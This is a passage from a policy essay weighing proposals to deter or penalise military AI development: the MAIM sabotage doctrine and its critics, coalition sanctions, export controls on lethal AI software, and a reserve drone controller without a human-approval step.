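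Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* contrasts AI development with nuclear deterrence, which has a clear trigger because everyone knows when a nuclear weapon has gone off. A state could expand its computing and automate its research a little at a time, so that no single step seemed worth a war. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* concludes that the MAIM proposal in its present form does not meet the conditions for stable deterrence, which include a clearly communicated red line.

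Hendrycks and Khoja answer that vague threats can work too. American generals have suggested that a devastating cyberattack on vital infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how devastating it would have to be. Rivals could also clarify their limits through talks or small acts of sabotage. Ambiguity may well make a cautious government stay further from a rival's limit, but a government can also cross that limit without knowing it and then mistake the rival's response for an unprovoked attack.

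David Abecassis of MIRI argues that automated research could reach superintelligence within days or weeks, before a rival could react. Hendrycks and Khoja say that in most projections it would take months to years. The disagreement is about the size of *b*, and nobody has yet observed such a process from start to finish. Hendrycks and Khoja add that better monitoring would let states set earlier limits with a wider margin.

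**Whether projects would stay vulnerable.** *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* says stability requires each side to see enough of the other's work and to be able to sabotage it. Hendrycks and Khoja say today's data centres are large, hot and badly protected. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if governments secured them, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. Supporters of MAIM therefore have a reason to want weaker security. Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* lists weaker security among the policies that would follow, along with building data centres far from cities and military bases so that an attack kills fewer people. But security weak enough for a rival's saboteurs would probably also let thieves copy the models.

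**Whether sabotage would lead to war.** A state with poor intelligence could attack a harmless project, and the victim might strike back. Hendrycks and Khoja say that any race to superintelligence creates this danger, and that agreed steps of escalation would reduce it. They are partly right, since frightened rivals might resort to sabotage even without a doctrine that treats it as normal. But such a doctrine could also make governments quicker to try sabotage on doubtful evidence.

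Delaney, who had criticised the idea earlier with Wildeford, tried to quantify it for a case in which the United States leads and China is the saboteur. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If it did, he gives a 60% chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would then back down. The chance of all three is about 25%. These figures are one analyst's judgement, and he notes that the steps influence one another, since China would be less willing to attack if it expected the United States to fight. He also thinks that whether such a standoff could last for years depends crucially on verification, because each side would fear that the other was building in secret.

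Fujimoto and Benz cite MAIM, a doctrine of sabotage, as a prominent example of arms control for military AI. MAIM would not restrain State B's drones. State A could disrupt a data centre for months, but State B can train a small recognition model in minutes and keep copies anywhere. State A would have to attack the drones or the factories that make them, which would be an ordinary act of war that State B could expect even without MAIM.

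### Action by small groups of states

Deeks doubts that states will agree on global rules for national security AI unless a crisis forces them to. She considers comparisons with nuclear arms control deeply flawed and expects AI to resemble hostile cyber operations, where states have found it very hard to agree on what is acceptable. Close allies would discuss standards among themselves, and most rules would come from domestic law. Against adversaries, these allies would use espionage, covert action, sanctions and criminal prosecution to slow and contest what they regarded as misuse.

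A group like this can act without a vote in Geneva or the Security Council, so an accused great power cannot veto the response. Its members may also share intelligence that they would never show to a wider body, which would give them better evidence to act on. Sanctions by several large economies hurt more than sanctions by one. The talks on autonomous weapons since 2023 have mostly supported her forecast, producing non-binding elements and another two years of discussion.

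The weakness is the phrase "perceived misuse". State B has not promised the group anything, so it may see sanctions as hostility rather than as a response to a particular act. If it expects the same treatment whatever it does, the penalty won't affect its choice. In the formula, an honest State B then incurs *L* as well, so *L* cancels out. The group could avoid this by announcing exactly which conduct it will punish and lifting the penalty when the conduct stops.

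Prosecution is a limited threat to officials who never leave their own country. It might work better against others who help the project, such as a foreign engineer who writes targeting software or a dealer who supplies the processors. They face the penalty personally and may gain little from State B's military advantage.

### A penalty for unconstrained weapons

None of these proposals attaches an agreed penalty to the discovery of an unconstrained weapon. *How to Slow the Spread of Lethal AI*, by Anthony De Luca-Baratta and Josh Curtis in The National Interest, comes closer because it is about software for weapons. They complain that the talks on lethal AI include few ways of enforcing the rules. They want the United States to act before a treaty exists, by tightening export controls on advanced software and sanctioning irresponsible actors, including those in allied countries. Researchers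 with federal funding would need permission to publish code with potential combat uses. De Luca-Baratta and Curtis are mainly concerned about software that could run a swarm and automate every step of an attack.

Under De Luca-Baratta and Curtis's plan, careless sharing or reckless use would trigger penalties, and the United States alone would judge whether either had occurred. The plan might slow State B if it depended on foreign software, but it would not punish State B for building its own system. It also would not assure State B of being left alone if it kept its promises. De Luca-Baratta and Curtis expect the plan at least to slow adversaries' adoption of autonomous weapons, giving the United States and its allies time to adapt. They also think it would build momentum towards international agreements and make a negotiated treaty more plausible.

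State A could penalize State B most quickly by dropping the constraint too. Because software is cheap to produce, State A could prepare a version of its control program without the approval step, keep it sealed, and load it within a day of proving a violation. State B's advantage would then last days instead of months. If this cut the gain from 100 to 30, the probability of detection needed to deter a cheap project with a modest penalty would fall from 63% to 31%. Unlike sanctions, this response wouldn't need other governments' support and would be just as effective in a war.

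But State A would be keeping an unconstrained system ready for use, and a violation by State B might look the same. Inspectors would have to tell a sealed reserve from preparations for an attack. Suspending the limit might also be illegal. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties generally lets a state suspend a two-party treaty after a serious breach, but not provisions that protect people in treaties of a humanitarian character. A rule that no drone may attack a person without approval could well be such a provision. And if a false alarm from a monitoring system led State A to remove the approval step from its drones, State B would see the change and do the same, ending the constraint on both sides.
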